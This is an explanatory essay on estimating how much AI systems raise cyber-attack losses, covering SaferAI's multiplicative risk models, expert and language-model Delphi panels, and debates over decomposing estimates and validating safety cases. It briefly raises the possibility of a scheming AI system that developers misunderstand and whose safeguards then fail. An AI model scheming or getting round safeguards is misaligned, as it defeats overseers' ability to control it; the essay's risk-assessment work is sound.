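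The alternative is to start from the AI system's capabilities and search for everything they might lead to, as Wisakanto and colleagues do in their workbook. Murray and colleagues consider that approach systematic but likely to produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Their own list is manageable, but it favours types of attack that have happened before. Experts had suggested newer possibilities, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving vehicles with a worm, a program that spreads by itself. The researchers replied that novel attacks probably make up a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. That assumption is reasonable for estimating average losses, but less so for a regulator who worries mainly about catastrophes, most of which have no precedent.

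The second step splits the expected yearly loss *R* into four factors:

$R = N \times A \times P \times D$

Here *N* is the number of attackers, *A* is the number of attempts each makes in a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *D* is the damage from a success. The researchers keep *N* and *A* apart because AI could draw in new attackers or let existing ones work faster. They then split *P* into the steps of the attack:

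$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$

Each $p_i$ is the chance of completing step *i* for an attacker who has completed all the earlier steps, so multiplying them doesn't assume that the steps are independent. The possible steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do under 14 objectives. The researchers include a step only if failing it would stop the attack. If an attacker has two ways to complete a step, the chance of completing it depends on whether they can try both. For example, if the two ways have independent 30% and 20% chances of working, an attacker who can try both succeeds 44% of the time, while one who has to pick one succeeds at most 30% of the time.

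How finely to divide an attack is a judgement call. Narrow questions are easier for experts to answer, correspond better to individual tests, and show which step holds attackers back. But a list of specific steps will miss some routes that an expert would allow for when answering a broader question. Two experts may also picture different routes, so that their combined answers describe an attack that could not happen. Murray and colleagues compromise by splitting *P* into many steps but not splitting the damage. They did not go further and map every path through one typical company's network because they had too little data and no single network represents all the others. They also considered estimating the cost of each step to the attacker, as other researchers have done, but chose probability because it applies to more kinds of risk.

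Their version treats every step as either a success or a failure. A break-in that leaves traces counts the same as one that doesn't, even though the traces may help the victim later.

### A baseline without AI

Uplift is a comparison, so the calculation needs figures for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. The researchers took these figures from crime statistics, incident reports and security companies' data, and an outside expert reviewed each scenario.

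This example is invented and far simpler than SaferAI's risk models. Suppose 50 attackers each make 20 attempts a year against small companies, and each success costs the victim $200,000. An attempt has four steps, with success chances of 0.5, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.4. Of the 1,000 attempts each year, 500 get past the first step, 200 past the second, 50 past the third and 20 past the fourth. *P* is therefore 0.02, and the baseline loss is 20 × $200,000, or $4 million a year.

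Real baselines are much harder to establish. Attackers publish little about themselves, and what they reveal is mostly about successful attacks, but *P* also depends on failed ones. To check their review process, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, though the test involved only one person in one field.

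Another approach starts from total losses and divides them among types of attack. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, begin with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound. Using the reported losses instead would make the baseline one-thirtieth the size. The choice of baseline would not affect a claim that AI doubles the harm, but it could easily determine whether the harm exceeds a dollar limit.

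The method does not work well for attacks that have never happened, because the baseline numbers of attackers and attempts are zero, and multiplying zero by any uplift gives zero. A catastrophic cyber attack on the US power grid is one example. In a July 2026 report listed on the *Threat Modeling* page of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Matthew van der Merwe calculates that such an attack would have to cut power to around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about ten thousand times more disruption than any recorded cyber attack on a grid has caused. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a different approach for entirely new threats.

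### From test scores to changed inputs

The most direct evidence of uplift would come from experiments in which some people attempt a task with an AI system and others without it. Murray and colleagues decided against using such studies because they are expensive and their results apply to one AI system that will soon be out of date. Some are also impossible to run, because researchers cannot recruit a state's best espionage unit as test subjects. Incident reports were too scarce to use instead, so the researchers chose benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that anyone can run cheaply on each new AI system.

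The researchers compared more than twenty cyber benchmarks and chose two. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay outsiders to find them. Both had tasks that AI systems of the time couldn't solve, and the researchers could rank the tasks by difficulty. Each factor in a risk model depends on only one of the benchmarks. Each benchmark has five difficulty levels, so using both would have meant asking experts about 25 combinations of scores for every factor instead of five scores.

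For each question, the experts then estimated a factor's value, assuming that a given task was the hardest an AI system could reliably solve and that attackers had full access to the system. They gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay between the two extremes. This was a form of Delphi study, in which experts make separate estimates, see how the others answered, and revise. Between the two rounds, they also discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by people with strong forecasting records.

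SaferAI ran the full process for only one of its nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. A complete set of answers was 50 estimates per expert in each round, covering ten factors at five difficulty levels. To reduce the work, the researchers left out any step that attackers already completed at least 85% of the time. One scenario still took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to the group's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. A large AI developer could easily afford that for every scenario, but it might struggle to find the experts, and eight weeks is a long time to delay a release. A shortcut would be to ask the experts directly for the total yearly harm, which some critics think would also be more accurate.

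In the invented example, the experts expect an AI system to bring in ten more attackers, let each make 30 attempts a year, and raise the odds of success at the first three steps. They don't expect it to change the damage from each successful attack.

| Input | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 60 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of passing step 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
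| Chance of passing step 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Chance of passing step 3 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Chance of passing step 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.02 | 0.036 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| **Expected loss per year** | **$4 million** | **$12.96 million** |

### Combining the estimates

The expected loss more than triples, although no single input in the table changes dramatically. Attackers increase by a factor of 1.2, attempts by 1.5 and the chance of success by 1.8, which multiply to 3.24. Suppose a regulator has set a limit of $10 million on the expected yearly loss from this kind of attack. The baseline is well under the limit, but the estimate with AI exceeds it by $2.96 million. The wording of the limit matters, because the AI system adds only $8.96 million and would pass if the limit applied to the added loss alone.

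The researchers also calculate how much each factor contributes to the increase. They use logarithms, which turn a product of gains into a sum:

$\ln 3.24 = \ln 1.2 + \ln 1.5 + \ln 1.8$

By this measure the extra attackers account for about 16% of the increase in the example, the extra attempts for 34% and the better odds for 50%.

So far every input has been a single number, but the experts supplied ranges. To combine these ranges, SaferAI uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each box holds an uncertain quantity and arrows show what it depends on. The benchmark scores are at the top, the attack factors depend on them, and the total loss is at the bottom. A user who enters a different score can see how the quantities below it change. Fault trees and event trees would be easier to read, but Murray and colleagues find them weaker at handling shared causes and uncertain inputs, so they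 built tree-like pieces into the network.

The calculation is a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, works out the yearly loss, and repeats this many times. Each run uses a single expert's answers because someone who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the others too. Mixing experts' answers would hide that and make extreme results look rarer than they are.

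The ranges can also shift the average. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as attempts per year, the researchers use a curve with a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*, and with this mean:

$\mu = \dfrac{a + 4m + b}{6}$

Suppose an expert in the example thinks 30 attempts per attacker is most likely, but the number could be as low as 20 or as high as 70. The mean is then 35, and the expected loss rises from $12.96 million to $15.12 million even though the best guess is still 30.

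Two simplifications probably make the results too low. First, SaferAI did not model how a higher success rate should lead more criminals to attempt attacks, although a Bayesian network can represent this kind of dependence. Second, the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average damage, but a few enormous attacks may account for much of the real harm. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extreme events separately. Their risk models also hold defences constant while attackers improve, and assume that no safeguard keeps attackers away from the AI system's abilities. These two assumptions push the estimate up, but nobody has shown that they offset the errors that lower it.

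### Language models in place of experts

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers replaced the human panel with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They prompted it to answer as five different cybersecurity experts and to give reasons for each estimate. It answered in a single round because a second round had made little difference in early trials. One human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

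The researchers ran the small-company ransomware scenario with both human experts and experts simulated by a language model. The two groups' probability estimates were close, differing by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the language model's estimates were often lower, by as much as 70%. Such errors multiply, so an estimator that is 50% too low on each of attackers, attempts and damage produces a total one-eighth of the correct figure. In the full calculation, the human experts estimated a much larger increase in risk than the simulated experts did, in places more than ten times as large.

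The language model was also less consistent about difficulty. It sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI system that could solve a harder task, even though the prompt specified that such a system could solve all the easier tasks too. The humans also had lapses. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing it, and another gave the same answer for every difficulty level.

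Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated the ransomware scenario with two other language models. (Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's cyber study.) The simulated panels were again close to the humans on probabilities and further away on quantities, but the direction of the error depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.1 predicted more uplift at the higher capability levels, while GPT-5.1 was more conservative. A regulator therefore can't correct these errors by assuming that language models always guess low.

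Lorenz and Fritz traced one gap between GPT-5.1's answers and the human median to the wording of a question. The briefing stated that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who do pay $550,000. The question was about the amount paid by those who pay, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the average over all victims, which is $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median at every capability level. Finding and fixing the same misunderstanding in a human panel would have meant calling the experts back.

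The same study also found that the simulated panels' estimates depended more on the language model than on the expert persona. In the first round, changing only the persona moved the answers by 2.4 percentage points on average, while changing only the language model moved them by 4.8. After the panels had exchanged views, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between language models was still 4.4. Five personas on one language model are therefore closer to one opinion than to five. If a developer submits estimates made this way, the choice of language model is an assumption that the regulator should be able to change.

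Human panels disagree as well. In an earlier SaferAI study of a single attack step, two expert panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, and Lorenz and Fritz found that GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of one of them. Lorenz and Fritz also tested language models on questions with known answers by having them predict AI systems' benchmark scores. The two leading models were off by about five percentage points on average. This is a good result, but estimating how many criminals would take up ransomware is a different sort of question, with no known answers to check the estimates against.

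### What the nine risk models showed

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with two levels of AI capability. One was the state of the art in October 2025, and the other was a hypothetical AI system that could reliably solve the benchmark tasks. With the AI systems of 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios:

| Scenario | Attacker level | Expected loss with 2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
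| Phishing and invoice fraud | 1 | Higher (largest rise) |
| Data theft and extortion | 2 | Higher |
| Stealing and selling access | 2 | Higher |
| Denial of service | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware, small company | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware, large company | 3 | Lower |
| Sabotage, small infrastructure | 4 | Higher |
| Sabotage, large infrastructure | 4 | Higher |
| Espionage | 5 | Lower |

The researchers picked scenarios in which they expected AI to help, so "seven out of nine" doesn't mean that AI helps with 78% of cyber attacks. The largest rise was in phishing, where success depends on deceiving people, and neither benchmark tests that ability. The phishing figure therefore depends mainly on the language model's general estimate of what AI can do.

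The two decreases are doubtful too. The language model's written reasons suggested that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, which is possible. But the researchers found that it tended to replace wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which can lower the mean even when the most likely value rises. Suppose the baseline for some input is most likely 10, with a range from 5 to 60. By the formula above, its mean is 17.5. If the language model changes this to a most likely value of 11 and a range from 8 to 14, the mean falls by 37%, to 11, even though the most likely value has risen by 10%.

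The main driver among the four factors varied with the crime, but it was never attempts per attacker. This is evidence against summarising the danger as "more attacks" or "better attacks".

In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' uncertainty grew with the assumed capability of the AI system. As the benchmark tasks got harder, the experts disagreed more about quantities, and their estimates allowed for increasingly extreme losses. More than three-quarters of the simulated losses fell below the mean, because the largest losses pulled it up. The language model's estimates did not show this growing uncertainty, so the eight scenarios without human experts may understate uncertainty at higher capability levels.

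To set the 2025 capability level, the researchers had to convert benchmark scores into the hardest task an AI system could solve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran. On BountyBench, the best result they knew of was 12.5%, from OpenAI's Codex running o3. Codex had solved the tasks ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. Those ranks add up to 113, close to the total of 105 for ranks 1 to 14, so the researchers treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had actually failed most of those 14 and solved three much harder ones. The researchers call the procedure imperfect, and a different rule could have given a noticeably different answer.

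This part of the study also seems to contain a mistake. The human experts had considered only five BountyBench tasks, so the researchers used the hardest of those that ranked below 14th. They chose a task from the LibreChat project, which they rank 13th in the text but 16th in a table. If 16th is right, they should have used the task ranked 3rd under their rule, and the human estimate of uplift from the AI systems of 2025 would probably be lower. Readers can find this discrepancy only because the researchers published the ranking and the rule.

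AI systems have improved a great deal since October 2025. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in its hacking ability. Epoch AI judged its ability to exploit software flaws to be about seven months ahead of the trend in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). The study's hypothetical AI system probably now represents current AI better than its "state of the art" does. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* doubted that benchmark scores reveal much about what Mythos Preview could do in the world. SaferAI replied that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation of its approach, and that it was working to add more realistic tests and incident data.

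Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but they think the results can still help people compare risks and set priorities. This is fair for comparisons within the ransomware scenario, where human experts supplied the estimates. Comparisons between scenarios are less reliable, because they depend on the language model's errors being about the same size in each scenario, and the researchers could check those errors in only one.

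### Editable files and later work

Critics can rerun these calculations only if SaferAI releases the working files. The study includes a full example for the small-company ransomware scenario, with both the baseline inputs and those changed by AI, so a determined reader could rebuild that model. SaferAI has also published the code for its language-model estimators. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment* it promised to release all nine completed risk models "in the coming months", but it isn't clear that it has done so. Until it does, outsiders can read about the other eight models but can't change an input and see the result.

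Other studies use parts of the method. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, also uses Bayesian networks, with phishing as its case study. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) asked experts about AI systems that help attackers write worms that destroy data. The median estimate of the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when the experts assumed that this ability was widely available. Expected yearly damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Halstead and Righetti stress that the sample was small, and their experts disagreed about which safeguards would help most.

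Anterola and colleagues applied SaferAI's six-step structure to both cyber and biological risk, and added an input that SaferAI had left out, a number that depends on how the developer releases the system. They multiply the harm from AI by this number. Access through a public interface counts as 1, restricted access counts as less, and releasing the system for anyone to download and modify can count as more. In the invented example, a value of 0.5 would halve the added loss to $4.48 million and reduce the total to $8.48 million, which is under the limit. A developer would therefore have a strong reason to argue for a low value, but Anterola and colleagues have weaker evidence for this input than for any other part of the calculation. They chose all the cyber inputs themselves, as illustrations.

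For biological risk, they stopped before producing a numerical estimate because they judged the evidence too weak to support one. Instead, they used the method to list what evidence was missing. SaferAI is working on its own risk models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Existing estimates of biological risk come from asking experts about the outcome as a whole. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The headline estimate isn't broken down into parts such as the number of attackers or the steps that AI makes easier, so a critic who doubts the fivefold increase can't trace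 it to any of them.

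## Whether the estimate is better than a direct expert judgement

One advantage of the biological forecasts over SaferAI's cyber estimates is that the experts gave the final answer themselves, so nobody had to choose a formula for combining many smaller answers. In the comments under SaferAI's post about its nine risk models, Fabien Roger, who works on empirical AI safety, and Jakub Krys, replying for SaferAI, argued over whether this makes direct estimates more accurate. Roger thought direct estimates would be better.

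### Roger's objection and SaferAI's answer

Roger's alternative is to tell cybersecurity experts everything known about a new AI system and ask them for the median yearly damage. He guessed that their answer would be better than a product of narrow estimates, even if the narrow questions came with the same information. His main reason was that the product leaves out effects that could change the result drastically, which experts can allow for when estimating total damage but not when estimating the odds of one step in an attack. If an attack becomes very profitable, many more criminals will try it. If companies lose too much money, they will spend more on defence, or a government will step in. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own software, though they may not install the fixes in time.

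These effects could easily outweigh everything else in the calculation. In the invented example from the previous section, the expected yearly loss with AI is $12.96 million. If high profits triple the number of attackers, the loss rises to $38.88 million. If defenders instead cut the attackers' success rate to a quarter, the loss falls to $3.24 million, less than the $4 million lost without AI. If the experts assumed in every answer that nobody reacts, their ranges would reflect neither possibility.

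Krys agreed that this was probably the biggest drawback of SaferAI's risk models, but he wasn't confident that direct estimates would handle it better. Experts in SaferAI's workshops had said narrower questions were easier to reason about, and it was easier to get them to agree on the answers. He didn't know whether multiplying those answers together would lose these advantages.

Roger thought that easier agreement was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree about the narrow facts but not about the total, they must disagree about how the facts combine. An organiser who asks only about the facts won't record that disagreement, because the formula combines them in just one way. Suppose two experts accept every input in the example, but one expects criminals to react and the other expects defenders to. Their totals would be $38.88 million and $3.24 million respectively. The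 risk model's estimate would be $12.96 million, and it wouldn't show that the experts differ by a factor of twelve.

Krys replied that experts who disagree about a total may just be imagining different attacks. The misread question about ransom payments in the previous section shows that this happens, and narrow questions make such misunderstandings easier to notice. But he granted that a mixture of interpretations might be useful, as averaging many forecasters is, and that SaferAI hadn't tested this.

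Roger is right about the hidden disagreement, so SaferAI's ranges are probably too narrow. His claim about accuracy is a guess, as he acknowledged. An expert who gives a single total may have thought carefully about criminals' incentives or forgotten them, and a reader can't tell which from the number alone. Krys's best argument, which doesn't depend on accuracy, is that a bare total doesn't show a regulator which step matters most or where two experts disagree, as with the biological forecasts. Roger accepted some of this, since he wanted experts to explain their estimates, with rough calculations if they liked. He would use estimates on narrow questions as evidence for an overall judgement instead of multiplying them.

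The direct question also has to be about the right quantity. Roger's version is about the median, which was below the mean in SaferAI's ransomware scenario. Expected loss is a mean, so a regulator with a limit on it would get too low a figure from the median.

SaferAI would like to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to find out where its formulas are unrealistic. Krys said SaferAI hadn't yet had the time to do this or the money to pay the experts. The extra work would be small, since each expert would add five totals, one per difficulty level, to the 50 estimates in a round. The totals would have to come before the other estimates or from a separate panel. Otherwise the experts might just calculate them from their other estimates.

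### Experiments on splitting an estimate

To support narrow questions, Krys cited three studies listed in *Uncertain Judgments*, O'Hagan's textbook on obtaining probabilities from experts. He added that they were old and might not apply to SaferAI's kind of risk model. In one of them, *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), Kleinmuntz and colleagues gave graduate business students 32 general-knowledge questions. The students' estimates were more accurate, and more consistent when they repeated the test, if they worked through a related event. In the simplest version of this method, someone who wants the probability of *A* estimates it with and without *B*, and then combines the answers:

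$P(A) = P(A \mid B)\,P(B) + P(A \mid \neg B)\,P(\neg B)$

This is a weighted average, and averaging reduces random errors. If *B* has a 50% probability, a guess that is ten points too high and another that is ten points too low cancel exactly. SaferAI's formula multiplies its factors, so their errors build up, and this study is only weak support for that formula.

*Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) is a closer test because it did use multiplication. The researchers recruited 280 people through a university newspaper. Some estimated quantities directly, and others estimated parts, which the researchers then multiplied. The table gives the typical factor by which people were wrong for six of the ten quantities.

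| Quantity | True value | Direct estimate wrong by a factor of | Split estimate wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, bushels per year | 4.24 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
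| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting an estimate into parts improved accuracy for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions and reduced it for three of the four small ones. It made estimates of the number of Argentine immigrants far worse, and there people were about as unsure of each part as they were of the total. MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that splitting is worthwhile when the total is extreme and uncertain, provided that people know more about the parts than about the total and don't err in the same direction on all of them.

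Yearly cyber losses are extreme and uncertain, but it's less clear that anyone knows the parts better than the total. The damage from a typical ransomware attack may be easier to estimate, but the public record doesn't show how many attackers there are or how many of their attempts fail. For those inputs, SaferAI's experts may have been in the same position as the people guessing about Argentine immigrants. MacGregor and Armstrong also expected people to have trouble with tiny probabilities, such as one in ten million, but they tested only large numbers.

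Henrion, Fischer and Mullin got a less encouraging result in *Divide and conquer?* (1993). They asked people for best guesses and ranges for quantities from an almanac. Splitting the quantities into parts made no significant difference to the accuracy of the middle estimates or to how well the ranges matched the truth. Direct estimates tended to be too low, and estimates built from parts tended to be too high. Accuracy did not depend on whether the experimenter or the participant chose the parts, which is some evidence against Roger's worry about organisers' formulas. But an organiser modelling organised crime has far more ways to leave out something important than one splitting up an almanac fact.

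niplav (2024), a pseudonymous blogger, had GPT-4 forecast 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and expected its direct estimates to do better. Instead, multiplying a chain of conditional probabilities improved the average logarithmic score from −0.439 to −0.206, where zero is perfect. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because GPT-4 had to write out its steps for the chain but could give only a number for the direct estimate. niplav suspected that the extra thinking had helped. A commenter on *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* had raised the same problem about people, who also tend to think for longer when they split a question up. Multiplying probabilities may also have improved the score simply by lowering the estimates, since about 70% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve to "no".

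*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of something much closer to what Roger wants. For each of 500 questions, an AI agent wrote three to five sub-questions, and GPT-5 researched and answered them. Gemini 3 Pro then read the answers and made one overall forecast without multiplying anything. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, improved from 0.141 without the sub-questions to 0.132 with them. The forecasts with sub-questions did better in 94.4% of resamples of the data, so the gain, though small, is probably real. Here too, the better forecasts drew on more research, some of it two days more recent.

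None of these experiments involved experts forecasting the damage from a new technology, so they provide little support for either SaferAI's view that its products are more accurate than direct estimates or Roger's view that they are less accurate.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

A more specific charge is that multiplying a long chain of probabilities makes almost anything look unlikely. The main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a forecast Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%. When Trump had passed four, Silver's estimates gave him a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put his chance of winning the nomination at 74%.

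Yudkowsky attributes overly low multi-stage estimates to three errors. People estimate each stage's probability from the world as it is now, instead of assuming that all the earlier stages have happened. They forget that there may be other routes to the outcome. They also avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so each added stage lowers the total probability, and anyone who wants a low estimate can get one by adding stages.

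Multiplying the probabilities of the stages is sound if each probability assumes success at the earlier stages. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected to calling the method a fallacy because the mistakes are in the inputs, and one recalled that the best forecasters in a large tournament used it all the time.

SaferAI's questions partly guard against the first two errors, because they are conditional in this way and allow for alternative routes. Experts' reluctance to give high probabilities is harder to fix, and it matters most for very capable AI systems. Suppose such a system would get an attacker through each of four steps 95% of the time, but experts estimate 85% for each step because they are uncomfortable going higher. The chance of completing the attack is then 81%, but the risk model gives 52%.

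SaferAI's totals aren't necessarily too low overall, because its estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage may be too high. These quantities have no upper limit, and Henrion and colleagues found that splitting an estimate into parts led people to overestimate such quantities. Nobody knows which error is larger.

### What it costs to assume independence

Yudkowsky's first error is easy to make because the right answers look strange. Suppose half of all attempts come from skilled attackers, who pass each of four steps with probability 0.8, and half from unskilled ones, who pass each with probability 0.2. The average is 0.5 a step. Someone who treats the steps as independent multiplies four averages:

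$0.5^4 = 0.0625$

As with Anthropic's August formula, the right procedure is to multiply within each group before averaging:

$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8^4) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2^4) = 0.2056$

The true rate is more than three times the other figure. With 1,000 attempts, one can follow the two groups through the attack:

| Step | Skilled attempts that pass | Unskilled attempts that pass | Pass rate among those that reached the step |
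|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 100 | 50% |
| 2 | 320 | 20 | 68% |
| 3 | 256 | 4 | 76% |
| 4 | 204.8 | 0.8 | 79% |

The pass rate rises with each step because unskilled attackers drop out, even though no step is easier than the one before. An expert who understood the question perfectly would answer 50%, 68%, 76% and 79%, and the product would be right. An expert who thinks about how hard each step is for a typical attacker will answer 50% for all four, and the product will be too low.

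The error can also be an overestimate. If half the attackers have an 80% chance of breaking in and a 20% chance of staying hidden, and the other half have the reverse, multiplying the averages implies that 25% get through both steps, but the true figure is 16%.

Krys called independence between the inputs a limiting assumption of SaferAI's risk models. SaferAI could add copulas, functions that link uncertain quantities so that high values of one tend to occur with high values of another. But experts would then also have to estimate the strength of each link, and Krys doubted that poor estimates of the links would be an improvement. Where the inputs are linked because the model mixes different groups of attackers, it is simpler to estimate each group separately and add the results. SaferAI already does this to some extent by limiting each scenario to one level of attacker, although attackers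 within a level still differ.

Roger's objection to estimates of the risk from scheming AI systems resembles Mowshowitz's objection to Anthropic's Claim 6. Roger argues that if a system is scheming, its developers have probably misunderstood something about its training, and it may be smarter than they thought, so the safeguards are likely to be worse too.

### Putting a number on confidence in an argument

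A developer that writes a safety case instead of a risk model can still use numbers, by estimating how likely each part of the argument is to be sound. That probability is different from the risk itself. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster who says that tomorrow will probably be sunny and is 95% confident in that forecast.

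They tried this on a fragment of a safety case which argues that an AI system can't do serious harm in cyber attacks. The fragment has seven components, and the conclusion needs all of them. For 95% confidence in the conclusion, each component needs a confidence *c* such that:

$c^7 = 0.95, \quad c \approx 0.993$

They also added up the doubts. A total doubt of 5% allows about 0.7% for each component, so the developer must again be 99.3% sure of each one. Adding doubts is the more cautious method, since the total doubt can't exceed the sum however the components are related. If the developer were only 90% sure of each component, multiplying would give 48% confidence in the conclusion.

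Barrett and colleagues thought it would be very hard to justify 99.3% confidence in claims about what attackers will do in future, and a complete safety case has many more than seven components. Several separate arguments for the same claim might help. If two independent arguments are each 80% likely to be sound, the chance that both fail is 4%. But if both rely on the same capability tests, one flaw in the tests could undermine both.

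Even so, they recommend the exercise because assigning the numbers requires developers to look for doubts systematically and lets them work first on the doubts that matter most to the conclusion. This modest benefit doesn't depend on anyone believing the final percentage.

Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, had already reviewed the published proposals for methods of this kind in safety engineering, and the evidence for them, in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). Supporters typically worked through one example in which the calculation gave a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway constructed cases in which the proposed techniques gave implausible results, and concluded that the techniques needed more validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system.

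A reasonable-looking rule for combining confidence can fail. Suppose a safety case claims that a developer has controlled ten hazards, and a reviewer is 99% sure that each of nine is controlled and certain that the tenth is not. Averaging the reviewer's confidence across the hazards gives 89%, although the claim is certainly false. Multiplying gives the right answer here, zero, but would be far too pessimistic in a case where the ten claims were either all true or all false.

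### Testing a risk model when catastrophes are rare

Graydon and Holloway's demand for validation applies just as much to risk models, and SaferAI hasn't yet compared its estimates with incident data. For catastrophes, there may be no such data. Suppose one risk model predicts a disaster every 100 years on average and another predicts one every 1,000 years. The chance of ten years without a disaster is 90% under the first and 99% under the second, so a quiet decade does little to show which is right. The first model would look clearly wrong only after about 300 quiet years, a run to which it gives a 5% chance. A nuclear regulator with a hundred similar reactors can collect 300 reactor-years of experience in three years. AI systems change too quickly for anyone to pool their records in this way.

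Ordinary crime provides far more data, but the data are not very good. Luca Righetti found no perfect source for yearly global losses from cybercrime and settled on a range of roughly $30 billion to $300 billion. The range that Anterola and colleagues used is just as wide and about three times as high. Nobody can check a predicted 50% rise against totals this uncertain. Changes in a single series, such as the losses that victims report to the FBI, would be more informative if the share of victims who report stayed about the same. An analyst would still have to separate the effect of AI from everything else that affects crime.

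Analysts can also test the experts. Hanea and Nane's *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* describes a method that scores experts on how well their stated ranges match the true answers and how informative those ranges are, then gives more weight to experts with better scores. This requires many questions from the same field with known answers because, as Bosse and colleagues point out, it takes many outcomes to tell a good 70% forecast from a worse 60% one. Over 100 such questions, one would expect 70 events if the first forecast is right and 60 if the second is, and chance typically moves the count by about five. Good scores on last year's ransomware figures are also only indirect evidence that someone can predict the effects of an AI system that doesn't exist yet.

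Roger suggested that risk reports should perhaps spend less space on detailed, nuclear-style analysis and more on how much real-world feedback a company will get before it's too late. He had been reading about American admirals in the Second World War, who took months to appreciate that convoys lost 4% of their tonnage to submarines while ships sailing alone lost 20%. The admirals could correct that mistake because they lost ships often and could survive the losses. A company that makes a similar mistake about a catastrophic risk may not be able to correct it.

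An explicit risk model can provide some of this feedback early, because it makes predictions about common events as well as rare ones. Researchers can't check a direct estimate of the chance of catastrophe until one happens, but they can check how many phishing messages succeed, or how often an AI system gets through one stage of a simulated attack. They can't validate the whole calculation this way. In the example with skilled and unskilled attackers, someone who tested a fresh sample of attackers on each step would measure a success rate of 0.5 every time. These measurements would match the model's inputs, but its total would still be less than a third of the true rate. To find the error, researchers would have to follow the same attackers through all four steps.

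## What the regulator receives, and the case for keeping a second model

A regulator could find a mistake like that only if the developer shared the structure of the calculation as well as the inputs. A developer could share much less, and a regulator could reasonably want more.

### From a bare result to a second model

In the invented example from earlier sections, an AI system raises the expected yearly loss from one kind of cyber attack from $4 million to $12.96 million, and the regulator's limit is $10 million. If the developer sends only the result, the regulator can compare it with the limit and with the results for other AI systems, but can't check the result itself.

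If the developer adds a report with tables of inputs, a reviewer can compare each number with outside evidence and redo simple calculations by hand. For example, changing the number of attackers from 60 to 80 gives a loss of $17.28 million. Checking the results this way is much harder when the inputs are ranges and a computer draws from them thousands of times. Many readers of the *Reactor Safety Study*, a report of this kind, could not follow it.

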